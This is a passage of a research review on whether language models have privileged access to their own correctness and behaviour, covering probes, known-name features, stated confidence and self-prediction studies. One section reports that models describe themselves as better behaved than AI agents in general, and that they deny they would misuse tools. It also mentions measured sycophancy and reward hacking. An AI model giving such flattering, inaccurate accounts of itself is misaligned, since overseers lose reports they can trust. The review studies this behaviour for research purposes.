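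When the predictors also saw the answer, the self-predictions averaged 0.81 and the cross-predictions 0.83. Most of the change comes from Qwen, which judged Llama's answers much more accurately than Llama did. Qwen knows more of the material and got 83.5% of the questions right. Also, a model that gives a wrong answer because it has a fact wrong will probably find that answer convincing when it sees it again, while another model may know the correct fact. Private evidence would have to outweigh this handicap, so the question-only version is the better test of privileged access.

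Training might have obscured an advantage the models already had, so Xiao and colleagues also had five smaller models predict their own and one another's correctness without being trained to do so. Self-predictions averaged an AUROC of 0.685, and cross-predictions averaged 0.694. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five models. Gemma3-4B was worse at judging itself than at judging any of the other four.

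### Learning from many models' records

A model that predicts another model's correctness can also learn from the mistakes of other models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, with each prompt naming the model that had answered. They compared this general predictor with eight copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on one model's graded answers. The general predictor did better for all eight models, with an average AUROC on MMLU of 0.866 against 0.825. It also predicted the correctness of Phi-3-mini, a model it had not seen in training, better than a copy trained on Phi-3-mini's own graded answers (0.876 against 0.853).

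Much of the skill in predicting a model's mistakes therefore carries over from one model to another. Part of that skill is knowing which answers are right. But the general predictor also did better in a version without the answers, presumably because models tend to find the same questions hard.

This comparison doesn't directly test privileged access, because both kinds of predictor started from Qwen3-8B and so were outsiders to all of the eight models except Qwen3-8B itself. The general predictor also learned from eight times as many graded answers as each predictor it was compared with. Its success mainly shows how accurately a well-informed outsider can predict a model's correctness, and so how much a model's private evidence would have to add for the model to do better.

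### How agreement can hide private evidence

Suppose models A and B each get 70 of 100 questions right, and they are either both right or both wrong on 80 of them. The questions then divide as follows.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 60 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 20 |

An observer who knows only B's results can predict that A will get the same questions right and wrong. This prediction is correct for 80 of the 100 questions, compared with 70 for always predicting "right". It is wrong for all 20 questions in the disagreement subset.

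B itself could be that observer. If B has private evidence about its own recall, that evidence will also predict A's success on most questions. B will then predict A almost as well as A does, even if A has equally good evidence about its own recall. A comparison on all 100 questions could therefore make it look as if neither model has private evidence when both do.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's activations contain information about its own correctness that another model's activations lack. The researchers used probes instead of asking models for judgements. Each probe read activations from the last token of a question, before any answer, and predicted whether a target model would answer correctly. A self-probe read the target's own activations, and an external probe read those of another model given the same question. The three main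 models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers also trained external probes on an embedding model, which converts text into numbers representing its meaning. Three datasets tested factual recall (TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA) and two tested maths (GSM1K and MATH).

On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage. Gemma's self-probes beat the external probes on factual questions, but its activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' correctness, so they may simply contain more information about the questions. Pairs of models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths questions, and this agreement could have hidden private evidence in the way the example describes.

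The researchers then scored the same probes on the disagreement subsets alone, deliberately without retraining them on those subsets. In the example, A is right on a disagreement question exactly when B is wrong, so a probe retrained on B's activations could learn to treat signs of B's failure as signs of A's success.

On factual questions, the self-probe now beat the best external probe in all nine combinations of model and dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. For example, in a version of the test that added a fourth, larger model as an outsider, Gemma's self-probe beat the best external probe on TriviaQA by 0.034 in AUROC, which closed 6.8% of the gap. In maths, self-probes had no advantage.

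The factual advantage also grew with depth. It was near zero in the early layers, which mostly represent the wording of the question. It became reliably positive between about a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, and generally increased after that. This fits the idea that the evidence comes from the model's attempt to retrieve a fact, since retrieval happens gradually over the middle layers. The maths results showed no such trend.

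### How strong the factual evidence is

The figures Ashuach and colleagues report for the four-model version imply that, on the disagreement subsets, the three main models' self-probes averaged AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 across layers. The self-probes' advantage was larger in the best layers, reaching 0.08 for Gemma on TriviaQA, but even there the self-probe scored only about 0.56. The probes may also understate what the activations contain. A given pair of models agreed on about four fifths of the training questions, so the probes mainly learned to recognise difficulty, which is of little use when one model is right and the other wrong.

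The advantage could also come from either model. If B's activations carry evidence about B's own correctness, an external probe that relies on it will do worse than chance on the disagreement subset, because there B is right only when A is wrong. A's self-probe could then outperform it even if A's activations carried no private evidence. An advantage therefore shows only that at least one model in the pair has activations that carry evidence specifically about itself. Ashuach and colleagues found an advantage in every pairing on every factual dataset, so this is probably true of at least two of the three models.

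Three of the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The fourth, Qwen-3-32B, also had a significant advantage in predicting its own correctness on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but not on Mintaka. It was harder to beat as an outsider predicting the other models' correctness. When it was included in the comparison, only Llama kept a significant advantage on Mintaka, averaged over layers. A larger model may have more private evidence, but larger outsiders will also be better at judging the questions.

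Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that most models could predict their own success better than chance, but that newer and larger models were generally no better at it, except for Claude models. Unless other models make the same predictions for comparison, such a trend can't show whether a model's private evidence about itself becomes more important as models grow.

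### What the question gives away

Even a very small model can predict fairly well from the question alone whether a much larger model will answer correctly. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters to make predictions about LLaMA-3-8B, which is several hundred times larger. The encoder could hardly have known many of the answers, but a predictor that used only the encoder's representation of the question reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

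Some of this comes from the way the datasets are built. For example, a model can get half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so recognising the type of question helps predict success. If a model does much better in science than in history, recognising the subject also helps. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the encoder scored 0.83 and a probe on LLaMA's own activations scored 0.89. When Seo and colleagues tested on subjects absent from the training questions, the encoder fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70.

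The difference between the two scores thus grew from 0.06 to 0.13. Seo and colleagues treat this difference as a measure of the model's awareness of itself, but it overstates that awareness because LLaMA has far more information about the world than the encoder does, including which people and places are obscure. Another model of LLaMA's size would have much of the same information, so an external probe on a comparable model, as in Ashuach and colleagues' test, is a stricter control.

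Ashuach and colleagues also measured how much their probes depended on the names and nouns in a question. When they replaced each question with "This text discusses" followed by a list of those words, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the three factual datasets. Much of the probes' performance on a full test set therefore apparently comes from how familiar the topic is. Familiarity is partly shared across models, because some people are more famous than others, and partly specific to each model, because two models may have learned different amounts about the same person.

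### Recall and truth

The private part of the signal may indicate whether the model is recalling something, but not whether it is recalling correctly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's factual errors into two kinds. In the first, the model has learned almost nothing about the subject. It may name Portland as Brenda Johnston's birthplace, for example, because Portland is a plausible city. In the second, the model has learned a strong association that leads it to a wrong answer. It may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with the city, and the correct statement that he studied in Chicago draws on the same association.

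To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt. If this changed the model's output more than the average change for correct answers, they classed the error as driven by an association. They then trained probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. In LLaMA-3-8B, the probes had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93 for errors without a strong association, but only 0.58 to 0.69 for errors driven by one.

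Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, because the researchers sorted errors by their resemblance to correct recall. But they found the same resemblance in parts of the model they had not used for sorting.

These results also roughly indicate how much of the recall signal is public. Views of a person's Wikipedia page separated correct answers from errors without a strong association with an AUROC of 0.87, close to the probes' 0.91 to 0.93. For errors driven by associations, page views did no better than chance (0.48), while the probes did slightly better than chance.

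This may help explain why self-probes did so poorly on the disagreement subsets. When one model knows a fact and the other doesn't, a self-probe can detect the failed retrieval. But if the other model has learned the wrong city, its activations will look much like those of a model that has learned the right one. Nobody appears to have counted how many disagreements come from wrongly learned facts.

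### Why maths may be different

Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success in maths depends on the structure of the problem, which any capable model can detect, whereas recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has memorised. On MATH, external probes did about as well as self-probes. On GSM1K, external probes did better at most depths, but that dataset has only 1,000 questions, and the disagreement subsets had 142 to 216 questions.

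Another possible explanation is the timing of the test. The probes read activations before the model began to answer, and the model could then write up to 2,048 tokens of working. If it went wrong because of a slip partway through, the earlier activations may have contained no sign of the error.

Results in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. The researchers trained probes on activations recorded before a model answered competition problems. The probes predicted how hard students had found the problems (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than they predicted how often the model would solve them (0.40 to 0.64). For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with its own success fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the researchers increased its reasoning effort. More reasoning gives a model more chances to recover from a bad start and to make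 a late mistake.

However, Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that probes trained to predict this model's success were more accurate than predictions from the students' difficulty ratings. They conclude that models represent a kind of difficulty specific to themselves. But problems that are harder for this model than for students may also be harder for other language models. To show that the model has private evidence about its own success, probes on its activations would also have to predict that success better than probes on another model's activations.

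An outsider may also have access to evidence that emerges during the working, since it can read the working. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares right and wrong answers to the same question, which removes differences in difficulty. After the first 48 tokens of each answer, a probe on the model's activations identified the eventual right answer in 71% of 237 pairs. A simple predictor that used only the words written so far identified it in 76%.

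### Whether the model uses the evidence

The probes' success doesn't show that the models use this evidence. Ashuach and colleagues note that their results are correlational and propose steering the model along the probe's direction to see whether this changes how often it answers correctly. For self-knowledge, the effect on the model's stated confidence would be more relevant.

Training can make models act on some evidence about whether they can recall an answer. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline questions where it had made errors that were not based on a strong association, and it then declined 82% of new questions of this kind. It also declined nearly 30% of the questions it would have answered correctly. But it may have been responding to how obscure the people in the questions were, which another model could judge too.

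Even if a model did use private evidence, it might not be representing its own knowledge. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A model also relies on its own activations when it labels a film review as positive, which would not usually be called introspection. They also require the model to represent something about its own states, such as the fact that it guessed an answer. Carruthers similarly says that a monkey can respond to a weak memory without thinking about its memory.

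A limited form of parity therefore remains plausible. The results on factual questions suggest that a model's activations hold more evidence about its correctness than another model's do. But when a model judges what it knows, it may still go by the kind of question and by what it has learned about AI assistants. Xiao and colleagues' results, which come from models' own predictions, are consistent with this. Tests of whether models can predict their own behaviour, rather than their correctness, give conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds no privileged access, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports some.

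Combining the two methods would be a more direct test. Researchers could train Llama and Qwen to predict from the question alone whether each model will answer correctly, as Xiao and colleagues did, and then score them only on factual questions that just one of the two models gets right. If each model predicted its own results better than the other did, the researchers could weaken the recall signal in the middle layers and see whether the advantage disappeared.

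## How a model registers confidence and ignorance

Researchers have to find a model's recall signal before they can weaken it. Suppose a user asks who directed an obscure film. Evidence about whether the model knows could arise when it reads the title, when it chooses whether to answer, or when it reviews its answer. Researchers have found internal signals at all three points, and any of them could be private evidence. But a signal can predict the model's mistakes just by marking the film as little known, which is a fact about the film rather than the model.

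### Recognising a name

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses sparse autoencoders to examine Google's Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many are active only on text with a recognisable theme.

The researchers had a model complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the names in between. They then scored each feature at the last token of the name:

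score = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

They picked the feature with the highest minimum score across the four categories. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, which has 2 billion parameters, this feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called *20 Angry Men*. A feature chosen in the opposite way responds to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*.

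Steering with these features changed how often the model declined to answer. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the "unknown name" direction made the model decline almost every time. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Adding the "known name" direction had a small effect overall, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

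The "unknown name" direction also made later heads attend less to the name, including some that normally carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt. The direction may therefore help to control recall as well as register whether recall will work. Steering with it only slightly changed the model's explicit self-reports. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

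In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude. An "I don't know" circuit is active by default, and features that respond to known names switch it off. The researchers suggested that Claude often invents answers because these features switch the circuit off by mistake. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of Polish language models, calls such features "known answer" features and distinguishes familiarity with a name from reliability about the facts. A model may have seen an actor's name thousands of times without learning where the actor was born, so a feature that responds to the name would wrongly indicate that the model knows the birthplace.

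### Whether the model normally uses these features

Ferrando and colleagues' steering added a direction about twice as large as the activation it was changing. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the same features matter at the values they normally take. They paired a question about a known name, c₀, with a similar question about an unknown one, c₁, and copied the feature's value from c₁ into the model's run on c₀. If Z₀ and Z₁ are the feature's normal values on the two questions, and Y(c, Z) is how often the model declines question c when the feature has value Z, then the share of the normal difference that the feature reproduces is

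ρ = [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

Che and Li found that copying normal values of either feature transferred only a small fraction of the difference between known and unknown names. A fraction of 1 would mean that the feature's value alone makes the model treat a known name as unknown. The "unknown name" feature made the model decline more often only when they pushed it beyond its normal range. The method can detect real effects, since a separate direction for refusing instructions did change behaviour at normal values.

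Che and Li also tried a broader direction, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the normal amount of this direction had a strong effect, while removing it had a weak one, perhaps only because the model holds a second copy of the information. In Gemma, removing it worked better than adding it. Together, these results suggest that models distinguish known from unknown names, but that the published features are not the main factor in whether a model answers or declines.

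If researchers count both wrong answers and refusals as failures, a probe for correctness may succeed by detecting that the model is about to refuse, and they may mistake this signal for self-knowledge. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) checks for this in Llama 3.2 3B, which declined 62.9% of the questions in one factual test. After the researchers excluded refusals, the model's activations still separated right answers from wrong ones. A probe for refusal beat the best prediction from the prompt's text by 18 percentage points on that test and 25 on another. Llama therefore seems to have separate signals for being right and for declining.

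The signal that leads a model to refuse may have little to do with ignorance. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals of questions a model can't answer with refusals of requests it shouldn't fulfil, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. The two kinds of refusal share this signal and differ sharply only in the final layers.

### Obscure to one model or to all

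An "unknown name" feature could work well without tracking any particular model's ignorance, because models tend to be ignorant of the same things. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five models in Arabic and English on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, sampling eight answers to each question. They called a fact known if at least three quarters of the answers were right and unknown if fewer than a quarter were. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown.

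To compare two models, the researchers divided the number of facts unknown to both by the number unknown to at least one. For models from different families, this overlap was 0.75 to 0.91. The same measure for known facts was only 0.16 to 0.61.

Chance alone would produce much of that contrast. Suppose two models each lack 90% of the facts, independently of each other. Both will lack 81% of the facts and at least one will lack 99%, so their ignorance overlaps by 0.82, the first figure divided by the second. Both will know 1% and at least one will know 19%, so their knowledge overlaps by only 0.05. Aijaz and colleagues calculated these chance levels for their own models and found that the overlap in ignorance was 1.1 to 1.6 times the chance level, while the overlap in knowledge was 5 to 12 times. What one model knows is therefore far from statistically independent of what another knows. Of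 the facts one model lacked, 76% to 99% were also missing from another, so a feature that only marked obscure subjects would look like a good detector of a model's own gaps.

Aijaz and colleagues also trained probes on activations recorded from three of the models before the models answered. The probes separated known from unknown facts with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.95, while page views of the subject's Wikipedia article reached at most 0.60. The probes were clearly picking up more than popularity, but it could have been some other sign of obscurity that every model shares, such as an unusual combination of names.

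The disagreement subset provides a better control. If Gemma's feature tracks Gemma's own ignorance, it should be active on names only Llama knows and inactive on names only Gemma knows. A feature for general obscurity would be about equally active on both. Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 titles of songs released after their models' training data ended and found that the "unknown name" features were more active on them. But new titles are unfamiliar to every model of the same age, so this result fits both explanations.

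Researchers could also change what a model knows by inventing a person, then training one copy of Gemma on facts about her and another on texts that repeat her name without the facts. Her name would still be obscure to every other model. If the feature became inactive only in the copy that had learned the facts, it would track that copy's knowledge. If it became inactive in both, it would track whether the model had seen the name before. That is still specific to the model, but it is a poorer guide to what the model can answer.

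Other signals seem to represent uncertainty in general. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature, active just before a chat model answers, that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It is also active on news reports that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, or that police have not disclosed a man's condition, neither of which concerns the model's own knowledge. The feature may represent only that something is unknown, regardless of who doesn't know it.

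In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) built directions for uncertainty by starting from words that express doubt or certainty and tracing back which activations make a model more likely to use them. They didn't use any model's errors to build the directions. Steering along these directions made models hesitate on simple questions. The directions, combined with a measure of how spread out the model's next-word probabilities were, also predicted errors in three reasoning models better than established methods did. A word like "dubious" applies as easily to a stranger's claim as to one's own, so these directions could serve both mindreading and metacognition. Researchers could test this by steering along them while a model reads about characters.

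### How a model arrives at stated confidence

When a user asks a model how sure it is of an answer, the model could work out its confidence then, or it could use an assessment it had already made and stored. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues compared these accounts in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt showed a trivia question and the model's earlier answer, then asked for a rating from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A line break separated the answer from the request. A model's activations at one token can't depend on later tokens, so anything at the line break that determines the rating must have been computed before the model read the request.

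Steering the model at the line break, using the difference in activations between high- and low-confidence cases, raised or lowered its confidence rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final token of the prompt, but in later layers, 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token just after the line break.

They then replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which reduced confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break recovered part of the lost confidence. They also moved activations at the line break from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one. This lowered the rating more than moving them between two high-confidence questions did, so the activations carried a level of confidence and not just an answer's content.

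In a shortened prompt, preventing the final token from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Preventing it from attending to the line break changed up to 21%. Preventing the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, at earlier layers. The model therefore seems to assess the answer at the line break and retrieve the result when it needs a rating. This can't be the only route, because each block left most ratings unchanged. In the original, longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also travelled through the many other tokens between the answer and the rating.

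The model's stated confidence reflected more than the probabilities it had assigned to the words of its answer. Six summaries of those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in confidence ratings, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Even with this extra information, the ratings were worse at separating right from wrong answers (AUROC 0.71) than the average log-probability of the answer's words (0.75).

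The researchers found no effect from steering at the token just before the answer, even though the activations there produce the answer's first word. Those activations should reflect how easy the answer was to recall, so stated confidence apparently depends much less on ease of recall than on an assessment of the finished answer. A model can assess anybody's answer this way, as it does in Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) method. The natural control is to present the same answers as another assistant's. If the activations at the line break and the ratings stayed the same, the signal would reflect whether the answer fits the question, regardless of who wrote it. The signal could still contain information that an outside observer lacks, because the assessment draws on what this particular model has learned, but only a comparison with such an observer could show that.

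### Confidence and the decision to answer

A companion study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models act on their confidence. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and got 63.7% right. The researchers measured its confidence as the calibrated probability of the option it chose. When they then allowed it to abstain, it did so 56.6% of the time. Its earlier confidence predicted these choices about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or wording, or the availability of relevant information. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

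The researchers then told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold. They fitted a model of its choices, in which the threshold at which it would abstain half the time was roughly

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

When GPT-4o was 80% sure of an answer, it would usually abstain if the confidence threshold in its instructions was above about 46%. For example, if the instructions were to answer whenever it was more than 60% sure, it would usually abstain even though it was 80% sure. It used its confidence, but it was much more cautious than the instructions required.

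To test whether confidence affects abstention causally, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence. Its abstention rate fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. They attribute 67% of this effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model used confidence to decide whether to answer.

That division is less informative than it looks. The researchers built the steering direction from cases that differed in the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, and they used the same gap to measure changes in confidence. The model abstains when abstaining is its most probable option, so the measure of confidence partly measures the decision it is meant to explain. Gemma went from answering a third of the questions to answering 93%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If the direction had carried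 much information about which answers were right, we would expect a larger fall.

Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers controlled for the probability of the chosen answer, which was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, and the researchers conclude that confidence drives abstention without privileged access to correctness. But an inaccurate signal can still be private to the model. Another model's confidence on the same questions would be a useful control. If Qwen's confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions as well as GPT-4o's own did, the signal would reflect the questions more than the model.

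Models often answer despite a signal that they shouldn't. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the highest logit among words that begin an answer with the highest among words that begin a refusal. In ten models, the gap between them separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the answer logit was still higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The researchers traced this to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. Those in earlier layers promote answering, and those in later layers counteract them, often too weakly. However, the unanswerable questions either have no definite answer or come with a passage that lacks the necessary information, so nobody could have answered them from what the model had. The circuit may therefore detect problems with questions without detecting gaps in the model's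 own knowledge.

### When stated confidence and accuracy part

How often a model admits ignorance can depend on the language of the question. Aijaz and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B expressed doubt on 51.5% of the facts it didn't know when they asked in Arabic, but only 5.0% when they asked in English. So whether the model expresses doubt depends on more than any internal signal of ignorance it has.

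Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for separate representations of accuracy and stated confidence in the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, one probe estimated how often the model would answer a question correctly, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's success rate over 50 attempts. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions, which would be 1 if they were the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

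In a space with thousands of dimensions, two correlated properties can produce nearly perpendicular probes, so perpendicular probes don't prove that the signals for accuracy and stated confidence are unrelated. When the researchers compared average differences in activations between high and low cases, the similarity was up to 0.26 if the model only rated its confidence. When the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so high stated confidence went with activations typical of wrong answers. Reading the accuracy signal and steering stated confidence to match it made calibration four to seven times better. This suggests that the models contained useful information that their stated confidence didn't reflect, though some of that information may only be about how difficult the problems are in general.

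Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, found that models were even worse at monitoring themselves partway through a problem. Four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved maths problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. Theron kept problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to locate the first mistake. At that step, average confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence distinguished sound steps from faulty ones with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56, and it fell by ten points or more at fewer than 10% of mistakes.

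The models could still respond to doubt that someone else supplied. Theron replaced the rating at the first mistake with 10% and let the model continue. Compared with a rating of 95%, this raised the recovery rate by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The same edit after a correct step made models abandon good reasoning and lowered their success rate by up to 22.8 points. The models treated Theron's number much as if it were their own assessment, and an outsider could have read that number just as easily.

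These models are small, and the required format may have encouraged them to repeat a high number after every step. Theron's results also cover only what the models wrote, so their activations could still have contained a signal of the mistake. Researchers could look for one by probing activations at the faulty step, but finding it might show only that a model can check written reasoning, whether its own or someone else's.

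## Whether a model's reports about itself are about itself

A company that wants an AI assistant to handle refunds might ask it how often it would break the refund policy for an insistent customer. The assistant could answer from information about itself or from a general idea of how AI assistants behave. To find out which, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, covering topics such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. The twelve entries, from six labs, were six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each of the three tested with and without step-by-step reasoning.

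Each evaluation measures how often a model does something under many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a right answer when a user disputes it. A model might give way on 40% of law questions but only 10% of chemistry questions. Blandfort and Pawar asked the models to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A model therefore scored well if it predicted higher rates for the subjects where it gave way more often, even if its predictions were wrong on average, and scored zero if it always predicted 0%.

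The most important control was to ask the model the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If a model's answers about itself reflect information specific to it, they should predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI agents do. Another control was to predict the model's behaviour from the average of other models' answers about themselves.

| What the models saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
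|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

When models were given only a description, their predictions about themselves had almost no relation to what they did. Seeing the exact questions helped, but their answers about themselves still predicted their behaviour no better than their answers about AI agents in general. The difference between the two (0.24 versus 0.28) could easily be due to chance.

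The figure of 0.35 understates self-knowledge. Averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors, so the average could be more accurate than one model's answer even if every model knew something about itself. A fairer comparison takes each model's answers separately. Their average correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

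The average of 0.24 also includes one unusual case, PropensityBench, which tests whether models misuse tools under pressure. There, predictions from the exact questions scored 0.06 when models answered about themselves and 0.43 when they answered about AI agents. Models tended to deny that they would ever misuse tools, and a constant denial can't show where misuse is more likely. On the other eight evaluations, both kinds of question had a simple average of 0.26.

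### How much there was to know

If all models behaved alike, a model could know itself perfectly and still have no advantage over a general theory of AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each model's behaviour was its own. Let r be the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and let c be the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach, given the noise in the measurements. Then

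self-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the other models' behaviour accounts for (0.6 / 0.9)², or 44%, of the predictable variation. The remaining 56% may be specific to the model. This is an upper limit on its self-knowledge, because a model may have stable habits it cannot report.

The share was about 0.04 for capability, since mostly the same subjects are hard for different models, and about 0.10 for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). A null result on either one is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge. The share was much larger for demographic bias and for two evaluations of whether agents follow company policy, where it reached about 0.97.

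On demographic bias, models saw everything that defined the test, and the questions about themselves and about AI agents both scored 0.26. On the two policy evaluations, the question about themselves scored higher (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02). But other models' answers about themselves scored 0.24 and 0.21, so this advantage is not clear evidence of self-knowledge. The policy evaluations are also a hard test of self-knowledge, because models saw only the beginning of each long interaction.

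Some results are consistent with a little self-knowledge. A model's predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with its own behaviour after the researchers controlled for how other models behaved. Most of this correlation came from demographic bias and sycophancy. But a model could achieve it by reading the questions well, without knowing anything about itself.

Frontier models' reports from a description were not detectably better than smaller models' (difference 0.02, 95% interval −0.12 to 0.17). When frontier models did predict themselves better, they also predicted other models better.

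### A flattering first person

Asking models about themselves did have one consistent effect, which was that they rated themselves more favorably than AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower when given a description of the evaluation, and 9 points lower when given the exact questions. On capability, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own rates to be higher.

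This gap counts against the simplest form of self-other parity, which predicts that a model will make the same errors about itself as about a similar assistant. Private evidence doesn't explain the gap, because it should make a model's reports about itself more accurate. A likelier cause is that developers train assistants to behave well, and assistants may also learn to describe themselves as well behaved. If so, a model could use one theory of AI assistants to answer questions about itself and about others, then adjust the answers about itself.

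### The case for privileged access

Models do better when they predict a single response instead of a rate. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models about the response they would give to a prompt, such as what its second character would be. The models had to answer immediately, without writing the response first. If a model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the right answer is "u".

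Models were poor at predicting their own behaviour at first, so the researchers fine-tuned each one on examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on the same examples. On new kinds of task, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. General ability can't explain these results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. A shortage of examples doesn't explain GPT-4o's lower accuracy on Llama either, since that accuracy levelled off at about 35% as GPT-4o was trained on more of them.

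Next, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of Claude's responses, none of which concerned self-prediction. On prompts where its responses had changed, its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If GPT-4o had relied on a description of itself memorised before the fine-tuning, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

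Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates itself by working out internally what it would write, then reading off the second character. This resembles Goldman's account of how Anna predicts what Ben will do, except that the model applies the method to itself. GPT-4o can't do this for Llama, because its own machinery produces GPT-4o's response. Self-simulation would also explain why models failed to predict features of longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. A model can't compose a whole story internally before producing its first word.

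The advantage also disappeared for sycophancy. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and GPT-4o predicted the same thing about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without special training generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). They tested this with a new benchmark, Introspect-Bench. In its four tasks, a model has to predict a particular word of its response, predict what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length, identify which of five similar questions led to a response it gave, or write clues that let a fresh copy of itself guess a secret word.

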